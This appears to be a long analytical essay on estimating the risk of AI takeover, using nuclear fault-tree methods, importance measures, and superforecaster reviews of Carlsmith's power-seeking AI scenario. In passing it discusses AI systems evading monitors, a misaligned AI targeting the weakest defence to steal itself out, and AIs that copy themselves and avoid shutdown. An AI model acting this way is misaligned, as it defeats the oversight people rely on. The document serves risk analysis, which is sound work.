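Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One analysis of an American collider put the risk of a particular disaster below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument did have a flaw, which no one noticed until the collider had been running for five years. It used the survival of the Earth and other bodies through natural collisions as evidence of safety, but observers can exist only where their planet has survived, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. A corrected argument gave an even lower risk.

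Tiny estimates can still be useful under this formula. It multiplies the chance of a flaw by the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, and nobody has a good way to estimate the second number for colliders. Ord and colleagues say that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also recommend using several independent arguments, since all of them would then have to fail for a catastrophe to happen. A later safety report on the Large Hadron Collider did this, giving three separate reasons to expect that any black holes the collider made would be harmless.

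The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote that report, later spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). No human argument is reliable enough by itself to support a number that small. Raju calculates that his own result has only about four chances in 10²⁴ of being wrong. That figure has the same weakness, and he acknowledges that its exact value depends on a simplified model.

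Reactor estimates of 1 in 20,000 are less vulnerable to omissions than much smaller estimates. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of missing something important, in which case the true frequency is 1 in 1,000. This possibility raises an estimate of 1 in 20,000 by about a fifth, but multiplies an estimate of 5 in 10 million by about 20.

For AI, the correction matters most to people who are very confident. If the strong optimist who put the risk at 0.01% has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and the risk is 5% in that case, the overall estimate rises to about 0.5%. With the same chance of error, Carlsmith's 5% would rise to 6.5% if the risk in the error case were 20%, and fall to 4.6% if it were 1%. Someone who is 99.9% sure of catastrophe should also become less sure, because almost any flaw in their argument would lower the figure.

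### What carries over to AI

Analysts of AI risk have nothing like the nuclear industry's records of pump and valve failures. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls this a difference of degree, and points out that engineers who feared for the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials either. Experts often have to estimate risks from imprecise and disputed evidence, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the shuttle engineers could examine damaged seals from earlier flights, whereas AI risk analysts have no earlier AI takeover to study.

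Lewis and colleagues' advice fits this situation well. They recommended using trees to map accident sequences even where data are poor, giving upper and lower limits where possible, and not assigning numbers to what nobody can quantify. Barrett and Baum's fault tree for superintelligence, which has no probabilities, is close to this approach. The nuclear record suggests that such a map can be useful before anyone trusts its overall risk estimate, since Rasmussen's team identified the kinds of failure behind Three Mile Island while their own estimate was still in dispute.

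Common causes of failure could be an even bigger problem for AI than for reactors, because two copies of an AI system have exactly the same faults, while even generators from the same factory wear out differently. A company that adds a second copy of an AI monitor may therefore gain even less than the company whose two alarms shared their detection software. Using different kinds of monitor should help, provided they fail for different reasons.

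Adding up the probabilities of cut sets works well for reactors because most of the basic failures are rare, but forecasters often give the steps in AI scenarios probabilities between 10% and 90%. Paths made of such likely steps would often occur together, so adding their probabilities overstates the total risk and could even put it above 100%.

AI developers could also collect near misses, such as cases where a system evaded one safeguard but another stopped it. To turn these into a risk estimate, they would have to judge how likely each case was to become a catastrophe. In the American nuclear estimates, most such probabilities come from detailed plant models, and AI has no equivalent.

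Reactor models are least helpful when someone is trying to cause the failure. The NRC staff note that estimates of core-damage frequency typically exclude attacks on plants. Unlike a tsunami, a thief or a misaligned AI system might look for the weakest defence. Suppose a company has ten defences, and getting past any one of them is enough to steal its AI system. Nine of them each stop 99% of attempts, and the tenth stops only half. An attacker who picks a defence at random has about a 6% chance of success, but one who knows which is weakest has a 50% chance. Bringing the weak defence up to the standard of the others would cut the informed attacker's chance to 1%, while improving any of the other nine would leave it at 50%.

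## Do step-by-step and direct estimates of AI risk agree?

Unlike nuclear engineers, forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past accidents to compare their models with, but they can check whether multiplying the probabilities of the individual steps gives a similar answer to estimating the probability of the whole outcome directly. The fullest published comparison of the two methods comes from a group of superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report.

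### The superforecasters' review

Open Philanthropy arranged a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, for the review. In September 2022, a group of 21 superforecasters, ten with expertise in AI, independently estimated the probability of each of Carlsmith's six steps and of the whole scenario. Other superforecasters then joined them to discuss the questions on a shared platform, and the larger group made its final forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The superforecasters' figures below are medians.

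| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable agents are possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Safe agents are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. Power-seeking agents do enormous damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
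| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six numbers | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Figure given for the whole scenario | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

After the discussion, the group's medians for the individual steps multiplied to 0.2%, but its median for the whole scenario was 1%, about five times as high. The 1% is even higher than the 0.5% chance of humanity losing power implied by the first five medians, although humanity has to lose power before step 6 can happen. This looks like the multiple-stage fallacy.

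In the first round, however, multiplying the medians gave 0.9%, three times the group's direct estimate of 0.3% for the whole scenario. This is evidence against the idea that multiplication always makes answers too low.

A group's step-by-step and direct estimates can look inconsistent even if every forecaster multiplies correctly, because the product of the group's medians may differ from the median of the forecasters' products. Suppose three forecasters estimate the probabilities in a two-step chain. One gives 20% and 90%, another gives 90% and 20%, and the third gives 20% for both. The median for each step is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. If the third forecaster instead gives 90% for both steps, the medians multiply to 81%, while the median of the products is still 18%.

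In 2022, 20 of the 21 superforecasters gave a number for every step. Multiplying each person's six numbers gives 20 totals with a median of about 0.14% and a mean of about 1.5%. Two people, whose totals were 16% and 8%, account for most of that mean. The choice of average alone changes the answer tenfold, so the fivefold gap in 2023 is only suggestive.

### Who made a direct estimate?

Superforecasters who took Carlsmith's survey read an explanation of the multiple-stage fallacy. They were asked whether the product of their probabilities differed significantly from "the probability you would've given" by estimating the outcome directly, and in which direction. This was worth asking, but someone who has just multiplied six numbers can't easily forget the result, which may influence their direct estimate.

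Most of the superforecasters seem not to have estimated the whole scenario separately from its steps. In 2022, seventeen of them gave clear enough answers to compare the product of their step probabilities with their figure for the whole scenario. The two match almost exactly for 13 of them. For example, one person's steps multiply to 0.38%, and that person put the whole scenario at 0.4%. These answers therefore don't show what the forecasters would have said if nobody had shown them the steps.

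Of the other four, three gave a direct estimate above the product of their steps (5% against 2.8%, 15% against 0.4%, and 5% against 0.007%) and one gave an estimate below it (12% against 16%). Yudkowsky would expect most of the gaps to run in this direction, but the two largest look more like misunderstandings. The person who gave the whole scenario 15% gave step 6 only 10%, and a chain can't be more probable than its least probable step. Perhaps the 15% included catastrophes that skip some of the steps.

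The person whose step estimates multiply to 0.007% gave the last three steps 7%, 5% and 6%, and the whole scenario 5%. These three step estimates look like unconditional probabilities. If they are, the 5% is a better guide than the product to what this person believed.

The superforecasters also answered separate questions about AGI. In the final round, they gave it a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1% they gave Carlsmith's scenario and about 12 times the product of their six medians.

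This two-step estimate covers more than Carlsmith's scenario. It allows another 130 years for the catastrophe, and it includes any loss of control over AGI, even one his six steps don't describe. The two estimates also start from different technologies. The group gave Carlsmith's capable agents an 80% chance of arriving by 2070, and AGI a 40% chance. Carlsmith says these figures are technically compatible, but he wonders whether the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap.

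A forecaster could therefore believe both the 1% and the 2.4%. The 0.2% is harder to reconcile with the 2.4%, because more than 90% of the risk would then have to come after 2070 or from outside the six steps. But all of these figures are medians, and perhaps no single member of the group believed both the 0.2% and the 2.4%.

### Carlsmith's other reviewers

Twelve people had already reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, using a very similar survey without the question about multiplication. Their estimates were much further apart than the superforecasters' medians suggest people should be. This selection includes Carlsmith for comparison:

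| Reviewer | Product of the six steps | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | 69% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 44% | 65% |
| Neel Nanda, AI researcher | 9% | 9% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 5.1% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, AI writer | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Nine of the twelve people gave probabilities for all six steps in the survey, and eight of those nine gave an overall estimate very close to the product of their step probabilities. The exception was Kokotajlo, who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a worry. Soares's total was 69% with six steps and 77% with three.

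Both men already believed that multiplying many steps gives answers that are too low, so their higher overall figures reflect that belief and aren't evidence for it. Soares's overall figure is also higher partly because, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he adds some probability for catastrophes that don't quite fit the steps, such as someone deploying a dangerous system by accident.

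Soares's estimate changes by a factor of about 1.1 depending on the method, and Kokotajlo's by about 1.5. Estimates from different reviewers can differ by a factor of millions, since Thorstad gave step 3 a probability of 0.1% and step 5 a probability of 0.5%. Switching from multiplying steps to judging outcomes directly would leave nearly all of this disagreement in place.

Carlsmith suggested to Soares a shorter calculation that makes the disagreement more explicit. A forecaster estimates the chance of AGI by 2070, then the chance that the pessimists at MIRI are right about what follows. To use invented numbers, if there is a 65% chance of AGI, a 10% chance that MIRI is right, and a 90% risk if it is, the risk is about 6% before counting any other possibility. The chance that MIRI is right covers all the connected judgements, so the forecaster can't forget that they are connected. But it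 is hard to find evidence for that number without going back to the separate steps.

The superforecasters' low numbers changed Carlsmith's mind only a little. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust forecasters on long-range questions, where they have less of a record. He also saw less reason to defer to them on step 6, which he thought was largely a question of ethics. Replacing their 40% for that step with his 95% would raise the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%. He accepted that if higher numbers from them would have raised his estimate, lower ones had to reduce it somewhat.

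### Ten steps to transformative AI

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders also used the step-by-step method to forecast when AI will arrive, in their 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They argued that ten things would have to go right within 20 years for AI to be able to do nearly any human task for $25 an hour or less.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability, if all earlier steps have happened |
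|---|---|
| 1. Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| 2. AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| 3. Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| 4. Cheap, capable robots are available | 60% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| 8. War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
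| 9. Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| 10. A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's first five probabilities multiply to about 1% and their last five to 38%, which gives 0.4% overall. They thought that even 3% was unlikely and that getting above 10% would take unreasonably high estimates for the steps. Ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of about 80% to reach 10% overall, while the geometric mean of the ten estimates is 58%.

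The superforecasters reviewing Carlsmith's report gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 30 times the ten-step estimate. Some of that gap must come from the definitions, because an AGI that costs too much or lacks a robot body would count for the superforecasters but not under the ten steps. It's hard to say how much of the gap this explains, since the superforecasters never estimated the ten steps.

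One commenter objected that the forecast's steps were strongly correlated. For example, cheaper AI and a large expansion of chip production would tend to occur together. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the steps were "massively correlated" and said they had allowed for it. Their 46% forecast for chip production assumed that the earlier steps had happened, and it would have been much lower without that assumption.

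Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection that careful conditioning can't answer. He thought many of the steps were not required at all, because unusually good progress in one area could make up for poor progress in another. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed numbers is above its average by requiring all five to be above theirs. If the numbers are independent, the chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But the sum can be above its average without all five being above theirs, and the chance of that sum being above average is 50%.

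Very efficient algorithms could make up for a shortage of AI chips, and a war might slow progress without stopping it. Christiano thought a forecaster should therefore add up the delays and ask whether together they push the technology's arrival past 2043. Suppose the deadline is 20 years away, progress would take 12 years without setbacks, and each of two possible setbacks would add five years. With one setback, the technology would arrive three years before the deadline. With both, it would arrive two years late. A chain that required both setbacks to be absent would wrongly count the single-setback cases as failures.

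Another commenter pointed out that the last five steps include only bad surprises. Good surprises could include an international race to build AGI, an expensive early system that makes scientific breakthroughs, or an economic boom that pays for more research. If each has an independent 5% chance of putting progress back on schedule, the total rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. One of the forecast's authors called it "very reasonable" to include such cases and said they had not explicitly done so.

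The same commenter questioned the 30% chance that war would derail progress, which relied heavily on Taiwan's importance in chipmaking. If step 5 has happened, chip production has grown enormously and Taiwan probably matters less. The author conceded that their figure might rely too much on where companies make chips today. This is a clear example of the error Yudkowsky describes, even though the forecast's authors knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and were trying to avoid it.

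### When early steps come true

Once a step has happened, its probability becomes 1, and the earlier estimate for the whole scenario rises accordingly. Carlsmith's first two steps now offer a fair test of this, although his deadline is more than 40 years away.

As of December 2026, step 1 has probably happened. The best AI systems outperform leading specialists in parts of science and programming, and they can carry out long plans. One completed the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that Anterola and colleagues describe. Carlsmith's definition also requires that the systems understand what more power would let them do, which is harder to test. The case for step 2 is stronger, because companies sell AI agents and spend far more than $1 billion a year developing them. One participant in the argument over Carlsmith's 80% estimate proposed that amount as a test.

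Step 3 is still in dispute, and no AI system has done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power. Granting only the first two steps changes the original estimates very unevenly:

| Forecaster | Original product | Product with steps 1 and 2 granted |
|---|---|---|
| Soares, six steps | 69% | 81% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 9.9% |
| David Wallace, philosopher, steps 1 to 5 only | 1.7% | 21% |
| A superforecaster who gave step 1 only 5% | 0.12% | 4.8% |
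| Superforecasters' 2023 medians | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Wallace, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, started with a third of Carlsmith's estimate, but ends with twice Carlsmith's once we assume that capable agents will arrive by 2070. He had given that only a 10% chance, though he thought that dangerous agents would probably do great damage. The superforecasters as a group had expected capable agents to arrive, so the assumption hardly changes their total. Two low estimates made in 2022 could therefore mean very different things to someone reading them in 2026.

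These new totals come from arithmetic on the original estimates and may not match what the forecasters now believe. If step 1 happened by 2026, the later steps have over 40 years to happen before the 2070 deadline, while the original estimates also covered cases where capable agents arrived shortly before 2070. The extra time is a reason to raise the total from Carlsmith's numbers above 9.9%. But everything else people have learned about AI since 2021 also affects the estimates for steps 3 to 5, and could raise or lower them.

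Someone who gave step 1 a 5% chance has a further reason to reconsider, because the belief that made that step look unlikely may also have affected their estimates for later steps, as with Silver's forecast of Trump. They can check this by comparing their original numbers with their current estimate. If the original numbers imply 4.8% once steps 1 and 2 have happened, but they now say 20%, they have either learned something else or had not fully assumed those steps when estimating the later ones.

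The ten-step forecast for 2043 is much harder to score. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was still predicting when AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, although its median date had moved about a year and a half earlier. Nobody can yet buy a system that does nearly any human task, including physical ones, for $25 an hour. Steps 6 to 10 can't be confirmed before 2043, because a war or depression could happen at any time until then.

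Even step 1 of that forecast is hard to judge. Christiano argued in 2023 that existing algorithms might already be enough if they had much more computing power, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought they clearly weren't. If step 1 has happened, the total probability rises only from 0.4% to 0.7%. If the first three steps have happened, it rises to about 10%, so most of the original doubt was about whether AI could learn quickly and run cheaply.

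AI's effect on research makes the outcomes of those steps especially likely to be correlated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a median estimate that AI doubles coding speed. The evidence behind this estimate ranges from a study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which may be an underestimate, to an Anthropic staff survey that averaged four times. If AI also speeds up work on algorithms, chips and robots, it could help complete several of the ten steps at once. Christiano thought that automated research would radically shorten the time to AGI and was among the most important considerations.

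### Direct estimates from larger groups

Direct estimates disagree widely too. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks from nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI and other dangers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%.

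The superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. AI specialists gave 12%. This sixfold gap is slightly larger than the one between the 0.2% product and the 1% overall figure in the review of Carlsmith's report, and neither group reached its estimate by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither group had persuaded the other much after four months of discussion, although the tournament rewarded good arguments.

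In a follow-up in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* paired 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people who were much more worried. So when a direct estimate differs from a product of step probabilities, it matters a great deal which group made each one.

By mid-2025, it was possible to score 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* explains, but the superforecasters had done so by more:

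| Test of AI systems | Specialists' probability for the result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The specialists' probabilities were 2 to 3.5 times as high. Faster progress in language models probably explains all three results. Multiplying the three ratios would make the evidence look about 17 times as favourable to the specialists, but only by treating the results as independent.

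An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress at first. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

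These errors are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters on how soon AI will acquire new abilities. They are a much weaker reason to distrust their review of Carlsmith's report, in which they gave step 1 a higher probability than he did. Their total was lower because they doubted that AI would do enormous damage, that humans would then lose power, and that this would be an existential catastrophe, and we can't tell from test scores whether they were right about any of these.

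A newer survey gives much higher numbers for a much less severe outcome. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between rounds, they saw each other's reasons and could revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. They gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance.

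In the survey, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to institutions such as democracy. The tournament's threshold for a catastrophe was about 800 times as many deaths, and the damage in Carlsmith's step 4 is ten times as much in dollars. The survey also reported means, which a few very worried experts can raise, while the tournament reported medians. The survey therefore isn't evidence that experts have become more pessimistic about AI takeover since 2022.

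A reader also can't get the overall risk by combining the 24 answers, because the categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 85%. But if the harms always occurred together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%. Someone would have to ask the experts directly for their estimate of the total.

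## How to find the weakest step

The published estimates disagree widely, so a reader may want to know which step to examine first. The "weakest" step can mean the least probable one, the one with the least evidence, the most disputed one, or the one whose failure would remove the most risk. The relevant meaning may depend on whether the reader is trying to refute a scenario, plan research or prevent a disaster.

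### Three importance measures

Reliability engineers rank the parts of a system by how much each one affects the total risk. Nuclear engineers have done this for decades. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined importance measures for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to compare a reactor's safety functions.

Let Q be the probability of the catastrophe, Q(1) its probability if a particular step is certain to happen, and Q(0) its probability if that step can't happen. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, define several measures, including these three:

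- Birnbaum importance is Q(1) − Q(0), the difference between the risk when the step is certain and the risk when it is impossible.
- Risk achievement worth is Q(1) / Q, the number of times larger the risk becomes if the step is certain.
- Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the step occurs, divided by Q. In an AI scenario, it is the chance that, if the catastrophe happens, at least one completed path includes this step.

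Here are the results for the invented four-step scenario, which has a total risk of 4%:

| Step | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A company builds the system | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 2. It has unintended goals | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 3. It tries to take control | 0.50 | 0.08 | 2 | 1 |
| 4. It succeeds | 0.25 | 0.16 | 4 | 1 |

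Fussell-Vesely importance is 1 for every step, because the only path needs all four, so this measure can't rank them.

In any single chain, the other two measures are highest for the least probable step, which here is step 4. This is because Birnbaum importance is the product of the other steps' probabilities, and risk achievement worth is 1 divided by the step's own probability. Raising step 4's probability from 0.25 to 0.35 increases the total from 4% to 5.6%, while raising step 1's from 0.80 to 0.90 increases it only to 4.5%.

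Someone who suspects that a low estimate is wrong should check the smallest number first. Haugen and Rausand suggest that engineers start with rough estimates, calculate each event's Birnbaum importance, and then spend most of their time finding good data for the events that score highest.

Birnbaum importance doesn't depend on how precisely a step's probability is known. Suppose a forecaster is sure that step 4 lies between 0.23 and 0.27, but thinks step 2 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. Varying step 4 across its range changes the total probability by less than one percentage point, while varying step 2 moves it from 1% to 7%. To find the step where better evidence would help most, the forecaster can multiply each step's Birnbaum importance by the width of its plausible range.

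### Two paths that share a step

A second path to catastrophe changes the ranking of the steps. Suppose a catastrophe happens if A happens along with B, C, or both. A could be the release of a dangerous AI system, and B and C two kinds of attack it might carry out. A has a probability of 0.5. If A happens, B and C are independent, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3.

If A happens, the chance that both attacks fail is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.44. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.44, or 22%. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to set aside any event that every minimal cut set contains, combine what is left, and multiply by the shared event's probability. Because the two paths share A, treating them as independent would overstate the risk at 23.5%, and adding their probabilities would overstate it at 25%.

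| Step | Probability | Risk left if the step can't happen | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0% | 0.44 | 2.0 | 1 |
| B | 0.2 | 15% | 0.35 | 2.3 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.3 | 10% | 0.40 | 2.3 | 0.68 |

Refuting A, the most probable step, would remove all of the risk. A critic looking for the step that is easiest to refute would choose B, the least probable, but refuting B would still leave a risk of 15%, more than two-thirds of the original.

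Risk achievement worth is highest for B and C, which tie because making either certain would raise the total to 50%. This measure is most useful for deciding which existing safeguards to protect. If B is unlikely only because of a particular safeguard, losing that safeguard could more than double the risk, even though strengthening it would reduce the risk by much less.

Fussell-Vesely importance differs slightly from the share of risk removed by preventing a step. For B it is 0.45, but preventing B removes only 7 of the 22 percentage points of risk, or 32%. The two differ because preventing B doesn't help in cases where both attacks would have succeeded, since C alone is enough. Haugen and Rausand call the share removed "criticality importance", and it is the better guide to prevention when several paths often occur together.

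In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that a group of components can matter a lot even if no single member does. In the example, preventing B removes 7 points and preventing C removes 12, but preventing both removes all 22. If one weakness makes both attacks possible, fixing it helps as much as preventing A.

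The committee also warned that gaps in a model distort its importance measures. Suppose the analyst missed a third path that doesn't need A and has an independent 10% chance. The true total is then about 30%, and preventing A removes only two-thirds of it.

Some nuclear operators classify a component as highly important if its Fussell-Vesely importance is above 0.1 or it passes other cutoffs. The committee said nobody knew how the choice of cutoffs related to the risk of core damage, and it preferred to calculate the effect of each decision directly where possible. A, B and C would all pass the 0.1 cutoff, so a threshold meant for a plant with thousands of parts is little help with a short AI scenario.

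A step's role also affects how people can prevent it. Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *Fault Tree Analysis*, give the example of an oil spill that needs both a burst pipe and an emergency valve that is stuck open. The burst pipe starts the accident, while the stuck valve only fails to stop it. Engineers can make the pipe burst less often, or find and repair the valve before the pipe bursts. Likewise, if a company's AI monitor breaks once a year and stays broken for 36 days, it is down about 10% of the time. Repairing it within a day cuts that to 0.3%, even if it breaks just as often.

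### The step behind a disagreement

Importance measures apply to one set of numbers. To find the step that most divides two forecasters, a reader can divide one forecaster's probability for each step by the other's. Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 25 times the product of the superforecasters' final medians, which he published in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

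| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Ratio | Logarithm of ratio | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable agents are possible | 65% | 80% | 0.81 | −0.09 | −6% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | −0.05 | −4% |
| 3. Safe agents are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 0.69 | −0.16 | −12% |
| 4. Enormous damage | 65% | 25% | 2.6 | 0.41 | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 8 | 0.90 | 65% |
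| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 0.38 | 27% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 25 | 1.39 | 100% |

Step 5, the disempowerment of humanity, contributes a factor of 8. That does not make it 8/25 of the disagreement, because the six ratios combine by multiplication, and adding them gives about 15 instead of 25. Logarithms solve this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

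log(a × b) = log a + log b

The logarithms of the six ratios therefore add up to the logarithm of the total ratio. Step 5 accounts for 0.90 of the total 1.39, or 65%. The table uses base 10, but any base would give the same shares. The first three shares are negative because the superforecasters gave those steps higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, which narrows the gap. Their combined probabilities for the last three steps alone differ by a factor of about 49.

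Raising step 5 from 5% to 40% multiplies the total by 8, while raising step 6 from 40% to 95% multiplies it by only 2.4. Comparing percentage points would instead single out step 6, which has the largest gap at 55 points, compared with 35 for step 5.

The effect of each change on the total, in percentage points, also depends on the order of the changes. Putting Carlsmith's 40% for step 5 into the superforecasters' chain raises their total by 1.5 points. Making the same change after replacing their other five numbers with his raises it by 4.5 points, although the change multiplies the total by 8 in both cases.

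Carlsmith and the superforecasters would therefore do best to discuss whether people could regain control after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. They may also disagree about where step 4 ends and step 5 begins, so the combined factor of 21 for the two steps is more reliable than either factor alone. Some of the overall factor of 25 may come from the method, since the superforecasters' figure for the whole scenario was 1%, only five times lower than Carlsmith's.

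Ratios are less useful when both forecasters think catastrophe is likely. Estimates of 90% and 99% differ by a factor of only 1.1, but the chances of survival they imply, 10% and 1%, differ by a factor of 10. In that case, it makes more sense to break survival into steps and compare those.

### Questions that would change a forecast

The most disputed step may be one that nobody can test in time. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore looked for questions that could be answered sooner and would still change people's estimates.

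In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues asked the sceptics and the worried participants in the Institute's 2023 follow-up study to propose such questions, most of which would have answers by 2030. For each of 33 questions, the participants then estimated the chance that the answer would be yes, and the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if it was. The researchers worked out the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no from these estimates.

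They ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects an answer to change their estimate. One version starts with a standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

H is zero when the event is certain or impossible, and highest when p is 0.5. The value of a question is the average amount by which its answer would reduce H, weighting each answer by its probability. Dividing this value by the original H gives the share of the uncertainty that the answer would remove.

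For example, suppose a worried person puts the risk at 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. Learning whether the event happens would remove about 5% of their uncertainty. For at least half of the participants in each group, the best question removed at least 5–10%.

Value of information can rank steps differently from importance measures. In the two-path example, learning whether A will happen removes 35% of the uncertainty, compared with 17% for C and 10% for B. If A had a probability of 0.99, learning whether it will happen would remove less than 1%, because we would already be almost certain of the answer. A's Fussell-Vesely importance would still be 1, so a nearly certain step can be the best one to prevent even when investigating it would tell us little.

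One of the best questions for narrowing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar AI-testing organisation would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, and its absence would make the worried group less so. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

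Part of the reason is arithmetical, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%. Another reason is that the groups cared about different things. The worried group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The study didn't measure the combined effect of several surprising answers, which could be larger.

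Sceptics and worried participants largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans in every relevant area, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult, and how well society would respond.

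The deadline also mattered a lot. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. When the researchers asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years, the median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe by 2100 may therefore be about timing rather than any step in the usual chain.

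The sceptical and worried groups used the same form of argument. Several sceptics said that extinction would require many things to go wrong, while one worried participant wrote that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that avoiding extinction would require many things to go right.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a more systematic way to find informative questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, then had eight superforecasters make quick forecasts to help select 13 for closer study. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, and 11 experts each answered some of them.

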